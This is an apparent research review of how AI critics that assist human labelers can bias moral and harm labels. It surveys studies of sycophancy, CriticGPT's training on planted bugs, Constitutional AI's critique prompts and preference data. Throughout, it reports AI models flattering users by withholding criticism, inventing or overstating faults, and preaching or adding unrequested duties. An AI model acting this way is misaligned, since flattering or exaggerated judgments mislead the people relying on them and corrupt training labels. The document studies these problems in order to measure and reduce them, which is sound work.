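In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with seven models and 200 posts from the forum. They first asked each model to evaluate "the narrator", using five differently worded prompts, and took the majority verdict. They then sent the model the same post as an ordinary user message. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer implied that the person had acted wrongly.

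When the models replied to the user, they withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical verdicts they had given about the narrator. GPT-5 withheld 40.6%. Changes in the other direction were rare, though the models had cleared few narrators. Llama made such a change on one post out of 25 (4%).

Isley and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models and found almost no difference. They presented each conflict once as the user's own and once as a neutral account in the third person, and measured

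Syc = P(more blame in the third person) + ½ × P(equal blame)

A score of 0.5 means the model is, on average, no more lenient toward the user than toward a stranger. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. The older open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

The results of Li, Menon and colleagues can be put on roughly the same scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 94% of narrators to be in the wrong and withheld 27.7% of those verdicts from users, which is 26% of all posts. It never changed a verdict in the other direction, so its score would be 0.5 + 0.26 / 2 = 0.63. The same calculation gives about 0.70 for Llama 3.3. These are large shifts compared with 0.47 to 0.50.

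Newer models may be less sycophantic on this kind of question, but the prompts also differed. Li, Menon and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the narrator and then sent the user's post without that instruction. A model that isn't asked to judge may not give an opinion, whoever is writing, so part of the gap could come from the missing instruction. Nobody has run the same models through both designs, which would settle the matter. A labeling project always asks its critic for an evaluation, so the smaller estimate is probably the better guide.

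A model could also score near 0.5 by being too kind to some users and too harsh to an equal number of others. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only whose side of the conflict the user is on. A rater is usually not a party to the conflict, so the critic would have to follow the rater's opinion of somebody else, which neither comparison tests.

Instructions to be courteous can also bring sycophancy back. When Isley and colleagues told models to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5's sycophancy score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. The scores barely changed when the models first formed a verdict and then only reworded it. A model can therefore be courteous and still judge independently, but developers who ask for courtesy shouldn't assume that its verdicts will stay the same.

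### The rater's mood

A critic could also react to how a rater seems to feel. Li, Menon and colleagues repeated their test after telling the models that the user had recently been sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. All seven models withheld more criticism on average. Averaged across models, the increase was largest for loneliness, at 12.9 percentage points, and smallest for joy, at 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increases, of 17 to 25 points.

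Joy had more than half the effect of loneliness, so tact toward vulnerable people doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern. Some models may treat any mention of feelings as a sign that the conversation is personal and that criticism is unwelcome.

On 400 posts with unpopular opinions, telling the models the user's mood often led them to take no position. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with an opinion in its independent evaluation, telling it that the user was angry raised the share of replies with no clear stance by 63 percentage points, although this result rests on only about 38 posts. A critique can therefore be sycophantic without praising the rater's view. For example, an irritable rater might get only general remarks about shared housing and not learn that the writer hid the visit, which the critique would have told a calm rater.

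### Conversation histories and profiles

A rater who works with the same critic for weeks leaves a long record of their opinions. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected such records from 38 students, who used a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten questions based on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations, and with a short "memory profile" drawn from those conversations. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

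| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Estimated change with conversations | Estimated change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain, Park and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. If they are right, a project could give its critic a rater's past labels and see little effect, then cause a large shift by adding "tailor your comments to this rater".

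Some of the change was not sycophancy in the sense used here. The share of writers cleared rose by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini after the models read unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the student, so they couldn't have been fitting their answers to the student. These models apparently become more lenient whenever the input is long, which would push all raters' labels in the same direction.

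Jain, Park and colleagues also tested whether political explanations came closer to the students' own views, as rated by the students. The explanations came closer only when the model could correctly infer those views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The students' messages were mostly about coursework and daily life, and often revealed little about their politics. Moral labels would probably reveal a rater's moral views far more directly, so a critic with access to them might infer those views more easily.

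The model's role may also matter. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models random user profiles with details such as age, education and personality. With a profile, the models generally validated users' feelings more. They also questioned the user's view of the problem more often when giving personal advice, but in debates, where the model was more like a peer, they became more open to the user's position.

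For questions from the Reddit forum, the profiles made the models warmer and more hesitant but didn't change how much responsibility the models assigned to the user. This is the result closest to labeling, and it is fairly reassuring. However, the profiles were random and didn't include the user's opinion of the case, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the model knows which verdict the user wants.

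In longer debates, the model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience. Kelley and Riedl count this as sycophancy, but it is less clear-cut than agreeing with a bare opinion, because someone who claims to have seen a policy fail at their own workplace is offering evidence, though weak. Raters who chat with a critic about an item will often argue this way, and a team would have to decide how much such testimony should count.

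### How far a model will move

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that models are less swayed by arguments for positions far from their own, whereas a critic that simply agreed would follow a rater to any position. They had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented each dilemma again with an argument for a position at a chosen distance from the model's own answer. When the position was one or two points away, the models' average answer moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it. At four points or more, it moved only 7% to 24%.

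The difference remained when the researchers controlled for a separate model's ratings of how persuasive each argument was, so weaker arguments for distant positions don't seem to explain it. In 157 trials at distances of four to six points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the proposed answer.

This is good evidence that a critic won't endorse whatever a rater believes, but weaker evidence against distortion. Suppose a critic would give the account about the flatmate a 4. If the rater leans toward 6, the critic would move by 0.6 to 1 point. If the rater were four points away, the critic would move 7% to 24% of the distance, which is still between 0.3 and 1 point. The resistance therefore comes partly from measuring movement as a share of the distance. Raters also rarely disagree by four points or more about borderline items, where critiques probably have the most influence.

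The arguments in this experiment included reasons, so some of the movement may have been justified. A rater's draft label usually comes with a short reason or none, and it would be harder to defend a critic that moved by a whole point in response to a "6" with no reason given.

### Two raters who lean opposite ways

Suppose two raters score the account about the flatmate. The lenient rater gives it a 2 because the friend was stranded, and the strict rater gives it a 6 because the flatmate had asked the writer to check with her.

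An even-handed critique would mention that the writer tried to call and later concealed the visit. The lenient rater, who hadn't thought about the concealment, might raise their score to 4, and the strict rater might lower theirs to 5. A sycophantic critic would instead tell the lenient rater about the missed train, the attempted call and the clean sheets, and the strict rater about the flatmate's request and the concealment. Both critiques would be accurate. The scores below are invented.

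| What the raters read | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| The same even-handed critique | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| A critique fitted to each rater | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The fitted critiques leave the average rating at 4, but they make the raters disagree more and don't produce the half-point correction that an even-handed critique would have. A team that compared only averages might conclude that the critic had no effect.

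The averages match only because lenient and strict raters are balanced. With three lenient raters for every strict one, the average would be 3 without critiques, 2.5 with fitted critiques and 4.25 with the even-handed critique. Fitted critiques would then push the average toward the majority's view, even though the critic is not biased toward either side.

Even if the fitted critiques left both scores unchanged, they could make the raters more confident in them. If one rater is confident in a 2 and the other in a 6, a project that sends only uncertain labels to a second rater may never check either label.

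### What agreeable feedback did to users

The experiment by Naveed and Fain gives some idea of whether readers would react this way. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four randomly assigned versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly agreeable, and one was told to be strongly agreeable.

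Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. With the accuracy-first version, opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions, compared with 26% to 28% for the other three. This difference fits the example of the two raters, but the paper doesn't report a statistical test of it.

Confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, again without a significant difference between versions. Participants lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% with the version that had no special instructions. The estimated odds of losing confidence were about five times as high with the accuracy-first version, though the confidence interval was wide (1.9 to 13.6). But participants also lost confidence in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly agreeable version, more often than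 with the uninstructed one, which is odd if agreement protects confidence. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the overall difference in confidence losses was just short of significance (p = 0.056).

Other experiments that Naveed and Fain cite found clearer effects. In one, sycophantic AI made people in personal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In another, sycophantic conversations about politics made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them. Sycophantic critiques could plausibly make raters more confident too, but a short critique of someone else's conduct may have less effect than a conversation about one's own quarrels or politics.

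In a second experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly agreeable one. The final emails, scored by another AI model, didn't differ detectably in quality. Perhaps the task was too easy for honest criticism to matter much, or perhaps the mildly agreeable version still gave most of the useful advice.

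Participants in the discussions rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful than the strongly agreeable one (3.66 versus 4.47 out of 5) and were less satisfied with it. The instructions changed both tone and agreement, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered the ratings. Either way, a team that chooses its critic by asking raters which one they prefer may end up with the more sycophantic one, and developers who train a critic on such ratings could make it more sycophantic.

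### When readers accept only what suits them

Even if the critic treats all raters alike, they can end up further apart through selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. After reading the even-handed critique, a lenient rater may remember only the attempted phone call, and a strict one only the concealment.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, looked for this effect in simulated decisions about teachers' employment in the Netherlands. Across two experiments with 1,509 participants, they found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. In the experiment that varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction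 came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

The result is tentative because it comes from one experiment with hypothetical decisions. It also covers only one kind of prior belief, stereotypes about the person being judged. But the mechanism would apply to any critique, even if the critic is neutral.

Selective adherence and sycophancy can produce the same labels, so to tell them apart a team has to vary the critique and the rater separately. It can first collect unassisted labels to see which raters are lenient on an item and which are strict. The critic then writes one critique after seeing a lenient draft label and another after seeing a strict one, and the team gives each critique to a random half of each group.

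If the two critiques differ in verdict or emphasis over several runs, the critic is sycophantic. If lenient and strict raters respond differently to the same critique, the raters may be reading selectively. The second comparison needs care because a rater who starts at 2 has far more room to go up than down, and extreme scores tend to regress to the mean. Having another group rescore the item without a critique would show how much scores move on their own.

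The right fix depends on whether the critic is fitting its comments to the rater's view or the rater is skipping the half of an even-handed critique that they don't like. Hiding the rater's view from the critic would prevent only the first problem.

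## How training and prompting give a critic its tilt

A critic is usually an AI assistant that developers have prompted, and sometimes trained further, to comment on texts. Its tilt can come from the assistant's original training, the further training or the prompt. Researchers have measured some of these effects directly in critics, mostly in one that reviewed computer code. The evidence for the other effects comes from assistants, so it applies to critics only if a model behaves similarly when used as a critic.

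### Training on faulty items

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4-family model to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each.

Most of the code in the critic's training data contained deliberately added bugs. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to spot. Each contractor then ranked three AI critiques of the code they had altered, along with a fourth made from their own description of the bug.

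The researchers had good reasons for this. A contractor who knows where the bug is can easily tell which critique caught it. Many ordinary answers have no serious fault, so a critic learns little from them about finding one. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

But a critic trained mainly on faulty items may come to expect a fault in everything. Suppose that 90% of the items in a harm critic's training data are harmful, compared with 10% of the items it will later review. It then reads a fairly innocent message, with features three times as common in harmless messages as in harmful ones. By the training mix, the odds that the message is harmful are

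9 × 1/3 = 3

or a probability of 75%. By the real mix, they are

1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27

or a probability of about 4%. A critic that had absorbed the training mix would argue that the message was harmful, and "nothing is wrong" would become a rare verdict.

This is only an illustration, because a language model doesn't necessarily learn the proportions in its training data so exactly. CriticGPT's main evaluations can't show how large the effect is, since they used only code with known bugs.

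McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

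Some of this difference must come from real faults that the first contractor missed. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Contractors may also have accepted some mistaken critiques. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed unassisted ratings of the same answers. In the other 76% of cases, CriticGPT described a problem that the contractor didn't consider serious, if it existed at all, and a less careful rater could have marked those answers down.

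Training on planted faults can also make a critic overlook other kinds of fault. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A harm critic trained mostly on planted threats might flag too many violent jokes and miss subtle humiliation. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant bugs that look more like ChatGPT's natural errors. This could reduce the omissions, but it wouldn't give the critic more practice with items that have no fault.

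### Faults found and faults invented

A critic's reward can counteract this tilt. To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors score each critique on whether it caught the known bug, missed anything serious, or contained trivial complaints or invented bugs. The contractors also gave each critique an overall rating, with instructions to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

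This training made CriticGPT more cautious. Its comments were more often correct than those of ChatGPT prompted to do the same job, but its critiques of naturally occurring bugs could be less complete. So rewarding a critic for its critiques doesn't always teach it to invent faults, at least when the raters are told to penalize invented ones and can check the code.

To find more of the missed bugs, the researchers added a search procedure. They forced the model to quote a passage from the answer and comment on it, kept the best drafts, and forced another quotation, for four rounds in all. Out of 28 candidate critiques, they chose the one with the highest total of

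reward-model score + m × number of quoted passages

where m is a bonus for each passage. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward-model score of 2.0, while a longer one with four comments scores 1.7 because one of its comments is false. With m = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 2.1, so the shorter critique wins. With m = 0.2, they are 2.4 and 2.5, and the longer critique wins despite the false comment.

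The search also forces the critic to write a critique every time, as in OpenAI's 2022 experiment with summaries, because each candidate critique starts with a passage to comment on.

McAleese and colleagues found that critics that caught more real bugs also invented more. OpenAI presents the search as a way to set how aggressively the critic looks for problems. At the usual setting, which produced about four comments per critique, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. OpenAI attributes this partly to fewer trivial complaints and invented problems. But the researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best labels. Finding out would have required collecting labels and training an assistant for each setting, which was too expensive.

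One published sample illustrates the trade-off in a task to write a function that opens files only from a safe folder. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name could get around the check. It then criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else, and ended with "these issues must be addressed". McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated some of the issues. A moral critic could similarly point out a real lie and then add two trivial lapses in an equally grave tone.

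Human review removes some of these faults. Critiques that contractors wrote by editing CriticGPT's drafts contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than critiques by contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues warn that even as critics remove some human biases from labels, they may introduce new consistent ones that could harm the assistant trained on those labels.

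The trade-off is probably harder to manage for moral critiques. A programmer can often check a reported bug by running the code, but a contractor has no comparable test for whether a joke is harmful. The penalty for inventing a moral fault is therefore only as reliable as the contractor's judgment.

### When readers reward style

If contractors can't check a critique, their overall rating may mostly reflect how well it reads. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared comments by people and by GPT-4o on ableist language, which presents disabled people as pitiable or inferior. GPT-4o first wrote seven short stories, each about a person with a different kind of disability. Then 110 disabled people marked ableist wording in the stories, explained the problem and suggested corrections. The researchers used these answers to put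 together a human annotation for each story.

More than 100 other disabled people compared these annotations with GPT-4o's. They agreed equally with both sets but significantly preferred GPT-4o's, citing their consistent narrative and accessible style. They also valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human annotations.

The human annotations were at a disadvantage in style. Smith and colleagues drew on the answers of 15 to 18 people for each story, so the writing was likely somewhat uneven. They also told the annotators to sound objective and educational, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal examples. A single fluent writer with more freedom might have done better against GPT-4o.

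Still, the result shows why approval is a risky reward for critics. If readers agree with two critiques equally but prefer the smoother one, a reward model trained on their preferences will learn to reward smoothness. Nobody in this experiment trained a critic on the preferences, so the effect on a critic is an inference. Good style also has some value, because a clear explanation is easier for a rater to check.

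The experiment can't show whether readers would also prefer an AI that found ableism where there was none. Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each story until at least two of three pilot readers agreed that it contained ableist content, so every story had something to find. But not every passage was clear-cut. In one story, Emily, a blind woman, makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment", and 33% of the participants who compared annotations considered the sentence ableist. Readers who wouldn't have objected to a sentence like this themselves could easily approve of a well-written objection to it.

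OpenAI's contractors also had trouble agreeing on which critique was better overall. They agreed much more often when they had a description of a known bug, and most often when asked only whether the critique had caught it. People rating moral critiques rarely have anything like a known bug to check them against.

The critic's tilt depends on what its readers like. If they take a grave tone as a sign of care, the critic will learn to moralize. If they like critiques that respect their own opinion, it will learn sycophancy, which the ratings in Naveed and Fain's experiment would probably have rewarded.

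### Safety training and written principles

Developers often train assistants to avoid harmful answers, and a critic built from such an assistant may keep that tendency. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential method for this training, developed at Anthropic. The method uses AI feedback based on a short list of written principles, instead of human labels, to train a language model to be harmless.

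In the first stage, the model answered a question designed to draw out harmful advice. It then criticized its answer and rewrote it in response, four times per question, each time using one of 16 pairs of instructions chosen at random. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers.

Many of the 16 critique requests are worded as if something is wrong with the answer. Five ask for ways in which the answer is, or may be, harmful or objectionable, and another four ask for the strongest argument in support of some criticism. Only five simply ask whether there is a problem. None asks for reasons the answer might be acceptable or warns against exaggeration.

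This assumption was usually correct for the first answer, since the model had no training in harmlessness and the questions invited harmful replies. But Bai and colleagues found that the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm, so in later rounds the model was often asked to find harm in an answer that had little left.

In their published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model first gives tips. After one critique, it advises against stealing and suggests food banks instead. The second critique calls this answer perfect, so the model could sometimes decline to find a fault. According to the third, the answer should discourage the user more strongly and point out that theft is illegal, which it already did. The model adds "Please do not commit a crime." The fourth critique objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for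 young children, although nothing suggests that the user is a child. One of the 16 requests asks about suitability for children, and the model had probably received that one. The final answer tells the user always to act ethically and respectfully toward others.

Over three critiques of an already harmless answer, the model made one false complaint, invented a young audience and ended up preaching. This is a single example, but Bai and colleagues report that their largest model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms.

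Such errors did little damage in this method because nobody used the critiques to label anything. They only had to make the next version less harmful, and an exaggerated critique could do that as well as a fair one. With the largest models, rewriting without any critique worked almost as well. Exaggeration would matter much more if a developer reused the same requests to write critiques for raters.

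In the second stage, an AI model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices. Too much training against this reward model produced assistants that were overly harsh, or that added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In another sample, a user asks whether one can trust Asians. The assistant reasonably objects to the stereotype, but it also urges the user to become an "equal opportunity employer", although nothing in the question suggests that the user employs anyone. An assistant that invents a duty for its user might well invent duties for the people in the accounts it critiques, but the paper didn't test this.

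As one remedy, Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles, and three of the 16 in the second stage now warn against answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. They also used all 16 principles across the comparisons instead of the same one every time, which made the reward model more robust.

A third remedy made the AI's choices less extreme. When the AI reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually ended up almost certain of one answer. The researchers therefore limited its stated probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference in score between two answers depends on the probability p that the first one is better:

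score difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 99% requires a score difference of about 4.6, while 60% requires about 0.4. With the limit in place, a confident verdict moves the scores about an eleventh as far, so the assistant gains less by becoming more severe.

Anthropic also changed its instructions to crowdworkers. In earlier work, it had asked them to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies. For the new comparison tests, it told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless.

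The researchers judged most of these remedies by reading samples, so the evidence that the remedies reduced preaching is informal. The remedies applied to the comparison of answers, and the critique requests from the first stage contained no such warnings.

### Where sycophancy enters training

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and developers train assistants on those preferences. Two 2026 papers question this explanation. Both study assistants, so applying their findings to critics is an inference.

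*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. A base model has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it which of two answers to favor. Two of the models, OLMo and Tülu, also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

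The table shows sycophancy scores in percent. "Pushback" is how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. "Opinion" is how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, so 50% would be neutral. "Social" averages several measures from the ELEPHANT benchmark, such as emotional validation and reluctance to give direct advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
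|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
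| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of supervised fine-tuning. They also used the models' internal activity to measure how sycophantic the training data were. The fine-tuning and preference data had similar averages in two of the three model families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning datasets.

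The largest jumps, of 27 to 35 points, are in the social scores. Part of these jumps may reflect ordinary courtesy, which Isley and colleagues found can raise such scores without changing a verdict. The pushback scores, by contrast, were lower after fine-tuning than in the base models.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other AI models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had gone through preference training. People's preferences could therefore have shaped the example answers before the small models were trained on them, which weakens the claim in their title.

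Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how strongly answers in three collections of human preferences validated what the user had claimed. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from annotators in five countries. Excluding ties, people chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third.

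Much of this preference was legitimate, because many of the users' claims were true. It is more worrying when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred answers that validated less. Training a moral critic on choices like those in Chatbot Arena could therefore reward sycophancy far more than one would expect from the overall gap of 8.6 points.

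Both research teams agree that a general human taste for flattery is too simple an explanation, but they disagree about where to intervene. Yang and colleagues would start with the pre-training and fine-tuning data, because preference training added little in their models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing how developers collect and balance preference data.

Their findings are compatible, since one paper measures models and the other measures data. A dataset can strongly favor flattery on some topics and still have little effect on a model that is already sycophantic. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three model families, the preferred answers in their preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones. Neither paper traced mistaken moral claims in a preference dataset through to the behavior of a model trained on it.

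Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested a reward that developers write themselves. An AI judge turned values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, and the researchers trained a small Llama model to score well on them. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when it was trained on criteria that played the same values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble; randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The increase is small, but it is a warning to developers who would have an AI judge reward critiques for being supportive.

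Sycophancy could enter critics at the same points. If most of the example critiques in fine-tuning agree with the draft labels they accompany, the critic can learn to agree before anyone rewards it for agreeing.

### The wording of the request

Even a well-trained critic depends on what the developer asks it to write. Consider another invented account that raters score for wrongness:

> I promised to water my neighbor's plants while she was away. I forgot for four days and two of them died. I bought the same kind before she got back, and I haven't told her.

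The table shows three ways to request a critique, each with an invented reply.

| Form | Request | Possible critique |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Explain how the writer's conduct was wrong. | The writer broke a promise, let two plants die and hid it from the neighbor. |
| Neutral | Was anything wrong with the writer's conduct? If so, name it and say how serious it was. If not, write "nothing wrong". | The writer forgot a promise and didn't admit it. This is minor, since they replaced the plants. |
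| Two-sided | Using only facts in the account, give the best case that the conduct was wrong and the best case that it was acceptable. | Wrong: the writer broke a promise and hid the result. Acceptable: they forgot by accident and replaced the plants. |

The leading request produces a critique with no false statements, but it gives the critic no reason to mention the replacement plants. The neutral request lets the critic name any fault it sees or find nothing wrong. The two-sided request can also force a poor argument, since the critic would have to defend the writer even if the writer had poisoned the plants out of spite.

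Leading requests can affect labels, as GPT-3's short explanations of why tweets were hateful did in the experiment by Wang, Hee and colleagues.

A request can also sway the critic by mentioning how somebody feels about the item. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models on the same situations, each written in eight versions. One version was neutral, one told the model to judge independently, and six added a line that, for example, made the user sound confident, unsure, distressed or eager for reassurance, or offered a counterpoint to the user's view. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while the counterpoint and the instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so.

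The paper's main score measures how much a model's answer depends on the version. If a model gives a sycophantic answer to k of the eight versions, the score for that situation is the share of pairs of versions that received different answers:

k × (8 − k) / 28

A model that is sycophantic in one of the eight versions scores 0.25, and one that is sycophantic in four scores 0.57, the maximum. But a model that is sycophantic in all eight scores 0, the same as one that never is, so Huang and colleagues report sycophancy under the neutral wording separately. On open-ended requests for advice, the models were generally sycophantic in most versions, so changing the wording could make less difference.

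Information about the reader can have a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Personal conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different user, but a long analytical text lowered it slightly. This suggests that personal content matters more than input length, a question that Jain, Park and colleagues' results had left open.

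Developers also often give a critic a role, such as a kind mentor or a strict reviewer. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 such personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated how agreeable the personas were on a personality questionnaire, then played each persona while responding to thousands of opinions followed by questions like "Don't you agree?".

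In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. But all nine models agreed less often on average with a persona than without one. Llama's rate fell from 36% to 5%. The set included many disagreeable personas, which explains part of the fall, but hardly all of it if 99.3% of the personas reduced Llama's agreement.

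The other four models behaved differently. Gemma 3 1B agreed more often when given a persona (59%) than without one (37%), and GPT-OSS 20B agreed less when its persona was more agreeable. The researchers scored the answers by matching keywords, which could misread replies written in character.

So telling a critic to be kind won't necessarily make it more sycophantic than it was with no role. It may become less sycophantic, while still agreeing more than a critic with a stern role would. These models were also responding to the user's own opinions. When a critic comments on somebody else's conduct, a kind persona could instead make it lenient toward that person, even if the rater is strict.

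## Measuring the tilt, and what it does to a training set

A team can review a sample of critiques and find that its critic exaggerates, but this won't show how many labels the exaggeration changed. To measure that, the team needs to run an experiment in which it randomly assigns which raters see the critiques.

### Four groups of raters

The team starts with items that already have a reference label, harmful or harmless, from a careful panel or the written policy. It then randomly assigns raters to one of four conditions: no critique, the critic's real critiques, critiques arguing for the opposite verdict, or neutral texts of the same length, such as a plain restatement of the item. The results might look like this invented example.

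| What raters read | Harmless items labeled harmful | Harmful items labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 10% | 70% |
| Neutral text | 11% | 71% |
| Real critique | 18% | 88% |
| Opposite critique | 45% | 55% |

The shift is the rate of "harmful" labels with critiques minus the rate without them. Here it is 8 percentage points for harmless items and 18 for harmful ones. The neutral text made almost no difference, so the extra reading doesn't explain the shift.

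Both rates rose, as they would in a threshold shift, but the rate for harmful items rose too much for that to be the whole explanation. The raters' sensitivity, d′, went from about 1.8 to 2.1. Their threshold is

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where H and F are again the shares of harmful and harmless items that raters flag. A lower c means that raters flag more readily, and here it fell from 0.38 to −0.13. If d′ had stayed at 1.8 while raters flagged 18% of harmless items, they would have flagged about 81% of harmful ones. So about 11 of the 18 points come from greater strictness, and the other 7 from telling harmful and harmless items apart better.

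This critic could still add many wrong labels to a training set. If only 10% of the project's items are harmful, the critiques add 9 flags per 100 items, about 7 of them on harmless items. The team should weight the two shifts by the project's real mix of items rather than the mix in the test.

The opposite critiques show how carefully raters check what they read. In the example, they raised the flag rate on harmless items from 10% to 45%, which means many raters accepted a bad argument. But a critic may defend an assigned verdict less convincingly than its own mistakes, so the team should also look separately at the real critiques that were wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a trial with a similar outcome: how often teachers adopt AI advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

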